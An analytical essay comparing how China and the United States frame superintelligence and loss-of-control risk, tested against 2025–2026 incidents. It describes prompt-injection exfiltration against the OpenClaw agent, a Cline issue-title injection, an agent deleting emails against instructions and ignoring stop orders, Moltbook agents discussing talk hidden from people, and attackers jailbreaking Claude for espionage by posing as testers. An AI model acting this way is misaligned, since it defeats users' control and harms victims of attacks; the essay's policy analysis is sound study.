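# How China and the United States frame superintelligence and catastrophic AI risk, and how this shapes their responses to incidents

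## Two ways of thinking about advanced AI

The United States and China are the two leading developers of artificial intelligence (AI), and scientists and officials in both countries have warned that it could do severe harm. Much American discussion starts from *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), meaning AI that matches skilled people across most intellectual work, and *superintelligence* (ASI, or SI in the US-China documents of 2026), meaning AI that far exceeds the best human minds in nearly every field. Chinese officials have more often started from what AI can do for factories, hospitals and government offices, and have dealt with its dangers one use at a time.

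For *How China Thinks About AI*, the journalist Derek Thompson (2026) asked a dozen specialists whether the United States and China see AI in the same way. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, drew a sharp contrast in September 2026. He said that in the United States, AGI has always been "the anchor for how everybody sees AI". When an AI system misbehaves or solves a famous mathematics problem, he said, Americans immediately ask whether AGI is close. He said that China, meaning its political leadership, "evaluates new pieces of evidence without the conclusion in mind". He added that the Americans who worry about safety may still be right.

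Sheehan is describing a *framing*, the background story people use to decide what an event is evidence of. Suppose an *agent* (an AI system that uses tools and accounts to carry out tasks, not only answer questions) gets out of its *sandbox*, the closed computer environment where its developers test it. Two people can agree on all the facts and still interpret the incident differently. Someone who expects superintelligence will see a small, early case of *loss of control*, the state in which people can no longer correct, stop or contain an AI system. Someone without that expectation will see a badly configured network and want to know who configured it.

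The incidents of 2025 and 2026 can therefore test Sheehan's claim. If he is right, Americans should have treated them as evidence of where AI is heading, and Chinese officials should have treated them as faults to trace and repair. His claim would be weaker if Chinese officials talked about loss of control as readily as Americans did, or if either country's responses followed commercial interest and rivalry more closely than beliefs about superintelligence. For now, the claim is one specialist's judgment in an interview, and his use of "everybody" may be too broad.

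### From Good's argument to capability thresholds

The Western line of thought goes back at least to 1965, when the mathematician I. J. Good published *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and its successors could design better ones still. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an *intelligence explosion*, a very fast rise in machine ability that would leave human intelligence far behind. He argued that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

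Researchers now call the loop in this argument, in which AI improves the AI that succeeds it, *recursive self-improvement*. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in California, built a long study of growth rates around Good's paragraph, and acknowledged that many people had come to question it. The doubtful step is the one from "better" to "explosion". If the first redesign adds one unit of ability and each later redesign adds half as much as the one before, the total gain approaches two units but never exceeds them. If each redesign adds at least as much as the one before, and takes less time, ability grows faster and faster. Good's premises do not determine which of these would happen.

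Good mentioned docility in passing, but the philosopher Nick Bostrom made it the central problem in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, where he argued that a superintelligent system would be hard to control and could take over the world to reach its goals. He reasoned that a capable enough system with almost any goal would have a reason to resist being switched off or having that goal changed, even if it didn't hate people, because either would make it less likely to achieve the goal. Sceptics such as the computer scientist Yann LeCun reply that a machine has no built-in desire to preserve itself. Bostrom's book nonetheless did much to spread concern about *existential risk*, the risk of something that ends humanity or ruins its whole future. Existential risk is the most extreme form of *catastrophic risk*, which covers any harm on the scale of mass death or worse.

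By 2023, the people building the most advanced systems were publicly endorsing the worry that AI could cause human extinction. The Center for AI Safety's one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk* calls for treating that risk as a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic signed it, as did Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the best-known scientists in the field.

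Companies then adopted procedures to address the worry. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen of them, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Elon Musk's xAI, made voluntary promises known as the Seoul Commitments. According to *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Scott Singer, 2025), the core of these promises is the red line, or capability threshold. A company decides in advance which abilities would make a model too dangerous, checks its models for them, and plans what it will do if it finds them. Someone who works under such a scheme will naturally treat an incident as evidence of how capable the models have become. Some thresholds don't presuppose superintelligence, since a company can worry that a model will help someone make a biological weapon without holding any view about machines that outthink humanity.

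### "AI+", and rules for one use at a time

China's top leaders began to pay close attention to AI in 2017. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) describes policy since then as cycling between control and growth, depending on how strong the leaders thought China's technology and economy were.

To control AI, Chinese regulators wrote rules for one application at a time, covering recommendation algorithms in 2021, deepfakes in 2022 (providers must label synthetic content conspicuously) and generative AI such as chatbots in 2023. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) recounts that their first concern throughout was "content security", meaning keeping AI output from upsetting the information environment that the Communist Party manages. The main regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC),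 oversees online content, data and much of AI. The rules regulated uses and left the underlying models mostly alone. Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group, writing in DigiChina's July 2026 specialist forum *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, says that officials regarded the safety of the models themselves as a distant concern while Chinese models lagged behind.

The "AI+" initiative reflects the growth-focused view, with the plus sign standing for whatever industry or service AI is to improve. According to Huanqiu's Chinese news report *重大部署!中国"人工智能+"行动"路线图"来了*, the phrase first appeared in the government's annual work report in 2024. In August 2025, China's cabinet, the State Council (2025), issued a plan for six fields: science and technology, industry, consumption, people's livelihoods, governance and global cooperation. The plan includes using AI in crop breeding, farm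 drones, medical diagnosis, virtual teaching and care for the elderly. It also sets a target for smart devices and AI agents to reach an adoption rate of more than 70% by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030.

These targets measure how widely people use AI, whereas the Seoul thresholds measure what a model can do. China could in principle reach its 90% target with agents no more capable than those of 2025, and an American company could cross a threshold with a model that nobody outside the company has used. Chinese leaders also consider AI important. Sheehan told Thompson that it is now "far and away" the technology they care about most.

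In his July 2026 speech to the World AI Conference in Shanghai, *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System For Global AI Governance*, President Xi (2026) listed AI alongside the steam engine, electricity and the internet, called it a new engine of growth and said he wanted it to be "a trusted tool for humanity". Much of the speech fits Sheehan's description well, but Xi also asked how people are "to get along with thinking machines" and called for measures "to forestall loss of control". Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, a German research institute, told DigiChina that this was Xi's first known mention of loss of control as a danger specific to AI. She thought it unclear whether he shares the worry about *alignment*, the problem of making an AI system's goals match what people intend.

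Part of the difficulty is that the Chinese term for loss of control, *shikong*, also covers failures far smaller than the ones Bostrom had in mind. Zhang Bo, one of the founders of AI research in China, remarked in 2022 that people had expected to lose control of robots only when the machines approached human intelligence, and that "we have already lost control while machines' intelligence remains so rudimentary". He was talking about neural networks that nobody could fully steer or explain. The essay *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, which quotes him, also reports that in the same period he counted biased algorithms and deepfake fraud among the pressing dangers. The term has appeared in official guidance since 2024, including the CAC-directed AI Safety Governance Framework, which is not binding, and its meaning has to be judged from the context each time.

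*Anquan* is even harder to translate. A translator's note to the State Council plan explains that it means both safety (protection from accidental harm) and security (protection from deliberate harm). English translators have to choose between the two. The Chinese officials who drafted a standard for chatbots and similar services gave it the English title "Basic security requirements", but *Basic security requirements for generative artificial intelligence service*, a translation from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, mostly uses "safety". The word also has a political meaning. Decoding China's *Security* explains that the Party's idea of "comprehensive national security" covers politics, the economy and culture, and that its main purpose is to protect the Party's own rule.

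A single Chinese text on AI *anquan* can therefore cover very different risks. In 2024, the national committee for cybersecurity standards told providers to guard against content that incites people to overthrow the socialist system. It also told them to be careful with models that can deceive humans, copy themselves or modify themselves, according to *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (Wasil and Durgin, 2024). The first draft of the national standard that grew out of these requirements did not mention such long-term risks.

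### Who speaks in each country

In the United States, the companies that build AI systems also issue many of the warnings about them. Some put the goal of superintelligence in their names, as Meta did when it called its language-model division a superintelligence laboratory (Asia Business Daily, *From AI Scholars to Far-Right Figures*). Researchers at nonprofits such as MIRI and the Center for AI Safety press for limits. Other people want faster progress, often to beat China. When Donald Trump returned to the presidency, Scale AI, a large American AI company, ran a full-page advertisement telling him that America "must win the AI war". Singer and colleagues judge that the White House under Trump has leaned towards opportunity and away from safety. The US AI Safety Institute has become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

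Even if AGI anchors American thinking, Americans who expect superintelligence disagree about how to respond to it. Sheehan told Thompson that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has said "it's all over" if the United States loses AI to China. The fear is that a superintelligent China could wreck American cyber and nuclear capabilities, though Sheehan said specialists in nuclear security find this very hard to accept. Yudkowsky has the same expectation about the technology but wants it stopped.

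In China, security bodies, above all the CAC, share responsibility for AI policy with ministries responsible for industry. The most important of these is the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT), which runs a think tank, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), and guides an alliance of AI companies.

Chinese AI companies fit Sheehan's account least well. Semafor's *Chinese AI firms scale aggressively to compete with US* (2026) reports that DeepSeek, best known for *open-weight models*, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and change, intends to become a "driving force" in developing AGI, and that its rival Zhipu will spend the proceeds of a stock listing on the same goal. A leaked transcript of an investor meeting in May 2026 also suggests that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, is pursuing AGI. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson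 Institute for International Economics told Thompson that Chinese firms take AGI and recursive self-improvement more seriously than most people believe, though he called himself an outlier. He thinks they see themselves as fast followers, who can leave the hard problems of alignment and security to the Americans and borrow the results. Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab adds that Chinese researchers tend to imagine AGI growing slowly out of robots and their contact with the physical world, while Silicon Valley more often imagines a sudden intelligence explosion inside a data centre. Sheehan was speaking of political leaders, so this evidence doesn't refute him, but it does limit how far his account applies to China as a whole.

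A smaller group of Chinese scientists talks about catastrophe in terms American safety researchers would recognise. Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University in Beijing, China's only winner of the Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, told the 2024 World AI Conference in Shanghai that humanity had found a way to create "a new species" many times more powerful than itself, and that "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated". Zeng Yi, who became known at the Chinese Academy of Sciences and is now a professor at Renmin University, told a Beijing forum in July 2026 that the risk of AI replacing people and driving them extinct has always been present. In the same remarks, published in Guancha's *曾毅：AI取代人类，并导致人类灭绝的风险一直存在* (2026), he said that AI must remain a tool and should never make people's decisions for them. So when Chinese speakers call AI a tool, they may be reassuring the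 audience, or they may mean that human survival depends on keeping it one.

Some of these ideas were present in China before ChatGPT. In 2015, Huang Tiejun, a professor at Peking University who later led the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, wrote about a "superbrain" that could improve itself recursively. He hoped that humanity would merge into it, but admitted that he could not tell whether it would bring angels or devils. Chinese experts avoid contradicting the Party, which raises doubts about how far their public statements can be trusted. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* reasonably argues that experts have considerable room to speak where the leadership has not settled on a view. Most of the remarks it collects are also unlikely to be a show for Western readers, because they come from Chinese speeches and articles that nobody promoted to foreigners.

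In February 2025 this group gained an institution, the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which opened at a side event of the Paris AI summit. It is China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes that Britain and the United States founded in 2023 to test advanced models. Its Chinese name puts development before safety. CnAISDA is a network of existing bodies, including Tsinghua, the Beijing Academy and research groups under MIIT. Its experts include Yao, Zeng and Xue Lan, an adviser to the State Council. Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, helped to build it. Singer and colleagues found that it mainly represents China abroad and advises the government. It does not test models itself, although some of its members do. Singer and colleagues consider its leading experts genuinely worried about catastrophe, but think the government backed it chiefly so that China could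 take part in international discussions.

### What scientists of both countries have signed

Chinese researchers have joined the main international warnings from the start. TechNode's *Leading experts warn of AI extinction risk backed by three Chinese researchers* (2023) identified Zeng and two Tsinghua scientists, Zhang Ya-Qin and Zhan Xianyuan, among more than 370 signers of the extinction statement. That October, Yao and Zhang joined Bengio and Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, in convening the first of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), near Oxford. The Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023) announced the group's joint call for research and policy to prevent unacceptable risks. The participants also called on developers to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets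 on safety, and on governments to define red lines. Any system that crossed one would have to be shut down immediately, along with all its copies.

In November 2023, China and the United States both signed the Bletchley Declaration, accepting that the most capable AI models might cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Scientists meeting in Beijing in 2024 went further, warning of "catastrophic or even existential risks to humanity within our lifetimes". In a July 2025 statement from Shanghai, published on the IDAIS page *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*, Yao, Hinton and Bengio say that some current systems already show both the ability and the tendency to undermine their creators' attempts to control them.

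The most demanding text came in October 2025, when the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that it can be built safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in." The signers included Hinton, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, former Trump chief strategist Steve Bannon, and Susan Rice, who was Barack Obama's national security adviser. Yao also signed, as did Zhang, according to Asia Business Daily. At the next IDAIS meeting, in London in 2026, both men signed a declaration about a nearer-term concern. The declaration, in Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026), warns that within a year people with little technical skill will have some of the cyberattack abilities of a state. It treats that prospect as a warning about biological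 misuse and, later, loss of control.

These documents show that the American worry has serious Chinese adherents, but they are weaker evidence of how many. Yao or Zhang, and usually both, signed every one of the scientists' statements described here. Wasil and Durgin, who gathered public statements from the two countries in 2024, found experts in both who feared AGI, intelligence explosions and systems that escape human control. One Peking University paper called catastrophe the default result of an intelligence explosion. But Wasil and Durgin searched for people who acknowledged extreme risks, and they say they did not try to measure how common such views were. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) is a similar collection from an organisation with a stake in the answer. Its most useful entry for judging Sheehan's argument is an official statement from 2023, when China's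 ambassador to the United Nations, Zhang Jun, said that AI must not become "a runaway wild horse" and that people must keep the ability to press a stop button.

### The December 2024 pledge

In December 2024 seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and Zhipu, signed a set of AI Safety Commitments (the "safety" is again *anquan*). The industry alliance that MIIT guides led the effort, and CAICT announced the commitments. Of the seventeen, only Zhipu had signed the Seoul Commitments seven months earlier. Singer compared the two texts and found "strong similarities", including some identical wording. In both, companies promise to attack their own models to find severe threats (red-teaming), to be open about what the models can and cannot do, and to set up internal structures for safety. He saw "a surprising consensus" among leading developers on the need for safeguards.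 One reason he gave for taking the promises seriously is that an earlier pledge by the same alliance laid the groundwork for China's binding rules on algorithms and deepfakes.

Alex Colville of the China Media Project, a group that studies Chinese media and political language, replied in 2025 that the shared words have different meanings. He cited standards that the CAC released that March. They list 31 safety risks, with violations of "core socialist values", such as undermining national unity, at the top. Companies must keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions for red-teaming and update it every month. Sample questions written to accompany the standard test whether a model will answer, for instance, that advocating human rights can threaten state power. Ten of the seventeen companies that signed the pledge had helped to draft the standards. Colville also asked models from DeepSeek and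 Zhipu to recommend exchange programmes for preserving Uyghur culture. They named none and replied instead that the government was protecting the traditions of every ethnic group.

Colville is right about what Chinese companies must do before releasing a chatbot, and reading "red-teaming" in the pledge as a promise to look for rogue AI goes too far. But he overstates Singer's claim. Singer found "strong similarities" between two documents, and Colville treats this as a claim about how two communities think. Singer also pointed out a large difference between the documents. The Seoul text centers on red lines, while the Chinese one has fuller requirements for securing data and infrastructure and mentions open-source models. He suspected that red lines looked too restrictive to a government anxious for growth. If Sheehan is right, another reason is that a company that does not expect its models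 to become uncontrollable has less use for a line marking the point at which they might.

Ten companies helped to write a censorship standard, but this does not show that they use *anquan* to mean only censorship. CAICT and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, both members of CnAISDA, belong to a group of Chinese institutions that, according to Singer and colleagues, test for problems ranging from output that the government thinks harms China's image to advice on making dangerous chemicals.

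## OpenClaw and the first Chinese rules for agents

OpenClaw is an open-source agent that the Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger released in November 2025. It runs on the user's own computer, takes orders through chat apps such as WhatsApp and Slack, and uses a language model to decide how to carry them out. Users have it clear their inboxes, book restaurants and check them in for flights. It became one of the fastest-growing projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, according to Reuters' *China Tech Hubs Fund Super-Efficient One-Person Companies Using OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026). Chinese users nicknamed it the "lobster" after its logo and spoke of "raising" one. By September 2026 the craze in China had cooled, and the United States had more copies running than China, according to Capelouto's *OpenClaw agent hype dies down in China* (2026).

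People in both countries therefore reacted to the same software within the same few weeks, which makes OpenClaw a convenient first test of Sheehan's claim that Americans, unlike Chinese leaders, judge AI by the prospect of AGI.

### What the agent can reach

An agent with the user's mail password can act on a misunderstood request, where a chatbot would just give a bad answer. The American security news site Krebs on Security (2026) points out that OpenClaw is most useful when it has access to everything, including the user's files, calendar, inbox, browser and chat accounts. The programmer Simon Willison uses the term "lethal trifecta" for an agent that can read private data, takes in text from strangers and can send messages out, a combination that leaves the data open to theft.

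The weakness arises because language models receive instructions and information as one stream of text, so a sentence hidden in a web page can work as a command (*prompt injection*). Researchers at the security company PromptArmor showed that an attacker can use this to steal a user's secrets without anyone clicking a link. A hidden instruction gets the agent to write a link to the attacker's site with the secrets in its address. When the agent posts the link in a chat app such as Telegram, the app automatically fetches a preview of the page, which sends the secrets to the attacker's site (The Hacker News, 2026).

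One attack began on 28 January 2026, when somebody sent Cline, an AI coding assistant, a problem report with an instruction in its title. An AI system that sorted Cline's incoming reports followed the instruction. The attacker then used several other flaws to put a malicious package into an official Cline update. As a result, OpenClaw was installed with full system access on thousands of computers whose owners had not asked for it.

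The most famous failure happened without an attacker in late February, when Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence laboratory, was trying OpenClaw on her own email. She had told it to confirm with her before acting, but it began deleting messages in bulk. The orders to stop that she sent from her phone had no effect, so she ran to the computer "like I was defusing a bomb". She lost hundreds of emails, according to the OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), an entry in a public database of AI incidents.

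Yue explained in Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* that the agent had lost her instruction to ask first because her inbox was so large. A model can hold only a limited amount of text at once. When a long job fills that space, the software condenses the earlier text, and in this case the condensed version left out her instruction. This was a very small case of loss of control, since for a few minutes she could not stop the agent from where she was, but it did not require a highly capable model.

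### Moltbook and the talk of takeoff

The more sweeping American interpretations came a month earlier and were about Moltbook, a forum where only agents were supposed to post. Its creator, Matt Schlicht, had an OpenClaw agent build it and said he wrote none of the code. Within a week it had more than 1.5 million registered agents. They exchanged observations about their owners, founded a religion called Crustafarianism and discussed how to talk without people watching.

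Elon Musk said the launch marked the "very early stages of the singularity", the point at which AI could surpass human intelligence (Associated Press, 2026). Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, called it "the most incredible sci-fi takeoff-adjacent thing" he had seen recently. *Takeoff* is the field's word for the start of an intelligence explosion. Axios' *No humans needed* (2026) said this was not science fiction and was frightening some of the smartest people in AI.

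Much of the evidence soon proved unreliable. The screenshots that Karpathy had shared were fake, according to Platformer's *Five ways of thinking about Moltbook*. In *Human Users Infiltrate Moltbook, the Social Network for AI Agents*, the reporter Hayden Field described people posing as agents and writing posts about machine consciousness. Moltbook also seems to have been quieter than the headlines suggested. According to figures in Krebs on Security, its 1.5 million agents had produced a little over 100,000 messages, so most of them can never have posted.

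Even the genuine posts had ordinary explanations. Platformer noted that Claude, the Anthropic model behind many of the agents, is known to drift into discussing consciousness when it talks with copies of itself. Scott Alexander, in *Best Of Moltbook* on his blog Astral Codex Ten, described an agent that offered an Islamic view of another agent's post. Its owner had it keeping a prayer schedule, and Alexander thought this task had put it in that frame of mind. He saw no evidence that it had a religion.

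Karpathy partly retreated in a follow-up, which readers copied to Hacker News. He called Moltbook a "dumpster fire" and accepted that people had prompted or faked many of the posts, some to earn advertising money. But he still claimed that nobody had ever linked so many fairly capable agents (150,000, by his count) through a shared, lasting forum. That claim doesn't depend on the fake screenshots, and it is a better reason for interest in Moltbook than anything the agents wrote. He also told people not to run the software on their own computers, saying he had run it in an isolated environment and "even then I was scared".

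Many other Americans never treated OpenClaw as a sign of takeoff. Goldman (2026), in *OpenClaw is the bad boy of AI agents*, collected warnings from security experts, and the specialists in Krebs on Security discussed exposed control panels, stolen passwords and careless installation. American reactions differed largely by profession. Sheehan's "everybody" fits Musk, and Karpathy for a few days, but not security specialists.

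Chinese media also covered the talk of takeoff. On 1 February the state broadcaster CGTN (2026) quoted Karpathy's first remark and mentioned observers who saw signs that the agents could organise themselves, but then qualified this.

### What Chinese agencies told users

The industry ministry, MIIT, issued China's first official alert about OpenClaw, which VOI's *China Warns of OpenClaw Security Threat* dates to 5 February. The ministry had found people running the software with inadequate security settings. It told organisations to check which of their systems were visible from the public internet and to tighten identity checks and access controls, but did not ban the software, as Channel Africa's *China warns of security risks linked to OpenClaw open-source AI agent* reported.

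CNCERT, the national computer emergency response team, issued a fuller warning on 10 March. By then the big Chinese cloud companies were offering one-click deployment of OpenClaw. CNCERT called OpenClaw's default settings "extremely fragile" (translated by China Daily, 2026) and said that an attacker who finds any way in can take over the whole computer, because the agent has such high privileges. It named four dangers: commands hidden in web pages, malicious plug-ins, published flaws in the software, and the agent misunderstanding an order and permanently deleting something important. It told users to keep the agent's management port off the internet, run it in an isolated environment, avoid storing passwords in plain text, take plug-ins only from trusted sources, and install updates.

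Other bodies followed within two weeks, and their advice overlapped heavily:

- **11 March, MIIT's vulnerability database.** Its "six dos and six don'ts" included granting the fewest permissions possible, never installing from an administrator account and never switching off the activity logs. According to Tom's Hardware's *China bans OpenClaw from government computers and issues security guidelines*, it singled out the link to chat apps, which could give the agent excessive power to read, change and delete files.
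- **13 March, a centre under the Ministry of Public Security.** It found faults in OpenClaw's design, default settings, plug-ins and control of behaviour. It warned that the agent's permission controls could fail during a task, so that it exceeded its authority or ignored the user's instructions, as Cui (2026), in *Guidelines released to curb OpenClaw security risks*, reported.
- **17 March, the Ministry of State Security.** China's main intelligence agency blamed malicious plug-ins, excessive permissions and poor maintenance. It advised encryption, monitoring and isolation, and cautioned that hijacked agents could spread misinformation, according to MLex's *China warns users of risks from 'OpenClaw' AI agent, urges tighter controls* (2026).
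- **22 March, CNCERT and an industry association.** They told individuals to use a dedicated device or a sealed-off virtual one, never their everyday work computer, and to keep sensitive personal data away from it.

If Yue had followed the last piece of advice, the agent would not have had access to her real inbox, and she would have lost nothing. Karpathy had given his own followers roughly the same advice weeks earlier.

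The agencies knew that an agent could go wrong with no attacker involved, but they treated this as one fault on a list. A Shanghai university's notice to its staff and students, *关于OpenClaw智能体软件的安全使用提示* (on using OpenClaw safely), shows how the warnings reached ordinary users. It lists eight risks, including dishonest installers who charge a fee and huge bills for using the model. The third is "hallucination and misoperation", which the notice describes as most noticeable with small or outdated models. Musk saw Moltbook as a sign of how strong AI was becoming, but the notice links mistakes to models that are too weak, and a user could reasonably conclude that a better model would fix them.

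### Bans and subsidies in the same week

In early March, government agencies and state-owned companies, including the largest banks, received private notices warning them against using OpenClaw on office computers, according to *China moves to curb use of OpenClaw AI at banks, state agencies* (2026), a Bloomberg report published in The Star. Some notices banned it outright, including on personal phones that used the office network, and one source said the ban covered the families of military personnel. Other notices only required approval in advance. Bloomberg suggested that the Party also feared losing control of a powerful technology to the companies behind it, as it once had with Alibaba. That would be a political loss of control, which is very different from the kind Bostrom describes.

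While regulators warned about OpenClaw's risks, other public bodies offered money and computing power to support its use. Shenzhen's Longgang district published draft support measures on 7 March, and a high-tech zone in Wuxi followed on 9 March, the day before CNCERT's warning. Shenzhen's measures would provide up to 2 million yuan (about $290,000) per project and seed funding of up to 10 million yuan, while Wuxi's would provide up to 5 million yuan, according to Caixin Global (2026). *Chinese Regulator Flags Security Risks Posed by OpenClaw* (Liao and Chen, 2026) reports that Hefei offered 10 million yuan in vouchers for computing power. On the day MIIT's database published its dos and don'ts, the national supercomputing platform gave every OpenClaw user 10 million free tokens, the units of text that models process, according to Caixin Global's *Tech Brief (March 12)* (2026). Shenzhen Government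 Online describes a "Government Lobster" operating inside a government network.

The warnings and subsidies are easy to reconcile if the fault lies in how people install the software, because careful installation then fixes it. They would be much harder to reconcile if officials had seen OpenClaw as an early sign of machines escaping control. To this extent, the episode supports Sheehan. But the warnings came from national security and industry bodies, while most of the money came from local districts competing for start-ups, so the mixed response probably partly reflects different offices doing different jobs. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China gave Bloomberg a simpler explanation, that Chinese regulators move extraordinarily fast but people were adopting agents even faster.

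### The May 2026 guidelines

On 8 May the CAC, MIIT and the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning body, issued the country's first policy document devoted to agents. Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026) presented it as part of the "AI+" initiative, and a CAC official tied it to the initiative's 2027 adoption target. Nineteen of the document's 38 numbered items describe uses, from crop advice to power grids and the courts, and ten deal with security and governance.

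The best-known line concerns the ability to discover, intervene in, block and recover from improper agent behaviour. A Reuters report from September, published in The Straits Times as *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), said the guidelines "require developers to improve" this ability. The text is weaker than that. In the bilingual version from the newsletter Sinocism, the line appears under an item on improving software tools, in the chapter on laying foundations for development, and calls for tools that detect abnormal behaviour and so strengthen these four abilities. It names no company that must have them and sets no deadline or penalty. The behaviour in question is "non-compliant" (*fei hegui*), meaning it breaks an existing rule. Trivium China's *CAC, NDRC, and MIIT lay the groundwork for agent regulation* (2026) was right to call the document "high-level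 opinions".

The item on decisions is more concrete. It calls for clear boundaries between what only the user may decide, what the agent may do with the user's permission, and what it may do alone. The user keeps the right to know about the agent's autonomous decisions and has the final say over them. In the full translation in Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents*, "loss of operational control" appears two items later, at the end of a list of risks that includes poisoned data, leaks of private information, tampering with algorithms and software flaws. In response, the three bodies propose research into security technologies and tests. Elsewhere they worry about children and old people growing emotionally dependent on agents.

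The rules will be stricter for agents used in sensitive sectors, where regulators are to decide which uses to allow and can demand registration, testing and recalls. For entertainment and office work, companies will mostly assess themselves.

More detailed standards followed in the summer. *AI agents get ‘digital ID cards’ under China’s first connectivity standard* (Cao, 2026) describes a national standard from June that gives agents digital identities, and the CAC-directed Framework 3.0 includes an appendix on agents. Binding rules came first for a different problem, humanlike AI, in new regulations that took effect on 15 July. ByteDance and Alibaba withdrew user-made agents from their chatbots before that date, according to *China's AI companion rules force Doubao, Qwen shutdowns* (Stanciuc, 2026).

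### What this approach catches, and what it would miss

The Chinese approach works well against the harms that OpenClaw had caused by the spring of 2026. Isolating the agent, limiting its permissions and vetting its plug-ins would have prevented or reduced nearly all of them, whatever one believes about superintelligence.

The final say is harder to secure. Yue had already set the limit the guidelines ask for by telling her agent to do nothing without her permission. Her instruction failed because it existed only in the text the model was reading. If the mail service had refused to delete anything until she pressed a button, the agent could have lost the instruction without harm. The guidelines call for "embedded rules and behavioral guardrails" but don't say whether these must be enforced outside the model, so a company could comply with just a written instruction like Yue's.

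Geopolitechs reports that many Chinese experts consider American fears about agents overstated, because the scenarios assume "unlimited resources and unlimited permissions". They argue that people can always impose hard limits from outside by capping an agent's computing power and credit, restricting its access and switching it off. This is a good answer for OpenClaw, but it assumes that the agent can't get around the limits. A capable enough agent may find a flaw in them, as the OpenAI agents did in July when they broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face.

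Sorting agents by use makes that possibility easy to overlook. An office assistant falls into the lightly regulated group whether its model is weak or among the most capable in the world. The guidelines also mention "potential impacts", so regulators could take a model's abilities into account. But the guidelines set no level of ability at which stricter checks begin, as the Seoul Commitments ask companies to do. They also say little about agents that a developer is still testing and that have no outside user to have the final say.

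Groups of agents are another gap in the rules, though the three bodies recognize the problem and call for research into identifying agents and resolving conflicts between them. Giving each user the final say over their own agent would not have given anyone control of Moltbook. Every owner could have approved every post by their own agent and still had no power over what 150,000 agents did together.

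## AI-run cyberattacks: the Claude espionage report and Mythos Preview

OpenClaw came from an Austrian programmer, so neither China nor the United States had much reason to see it as the other's weapon. AI-run hacking, however, involved both countries from the start. In November 2025 the American company Anthropic accused a Chinese state-backed group of using its model Claude to spy on companies and governments. Ten months later, China's minister of state security named two American models as a danger to his country's critical infrastructure. Ordinary rivalry could explain both reactions, whatever either side believed about superintelligence.

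### The campaign of September 2025

Anthropic noticed the operation in mid-September 2025 and described it two months later in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). The attackers targeted roughly 30 organisations in several countries, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that they broke into "a handful" of them.

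Anthropic trains Claude to refuse this kind of work, but the attackers got round the training by deceiving Claude. They posed as employees of security firms and told Claude it was testing a client's defences. They also broke the attack into small technical jobs, each of which looked legitimate on its own. Their software handed these jobs to many copies of Claude at once and kept track of the results.

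Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets, decided when to go from scouting a network to breaking in, and approved which data to take. In one sequence Anthropic describes, Claude worked for one to four hours and its human operator for two to ten minutes. The percentage therefore measures labour and is little evidence of who was in charge. The operators could have stopped the attack at any of these decisions, so they had not lost control of their agents. Anthropic, however, had lost some control, because its model was doing what the company had trained it not to do.

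Over the following ten days Anthropic banned the accounts it could identify, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities. It later improved its systems for detecting hackers among its users. It argued that it still makes sense to build models that can do this because defenders need the same abilities, and its own investigators had used Claude to work through the evidence.

Anthropic's account never mentions AGI or superintelligence, but the company did treat the case as part of a trend. It predicted that sophisticated attacks would keep getting easier, and thought that groups with less skill and money could potentially already carry out attacks on this scale. US Senator Chris Murphy went further, writing online that AI was "going to destroy us" unless regulation became a national priority at once. LeCun, a critic of Bostrom's argument, replied that people who hoped to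 regulate open-source models out of existence were manipulating Murphy.

### What outsiders could check

Many security researchers were unconvinced. Kevin Beaumont, a British specialist, complained that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, the technical traces that let other organisations search their systems for the same intruder. Dan Tentler, who runs the security company Phobos Group, did not believe that attackers could get these models to do so much more than other users can.

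Beaumont's complaint is the more serious of the two. Besides leaving out the traces, Anthropic names no victims and does not explain how it tied the group to the Chinese state, so outsiders have to take both the attribution and the 80 to 90% figure on trust. A story about how much Claude can do also helps Anthropic sell Claude to defenders.

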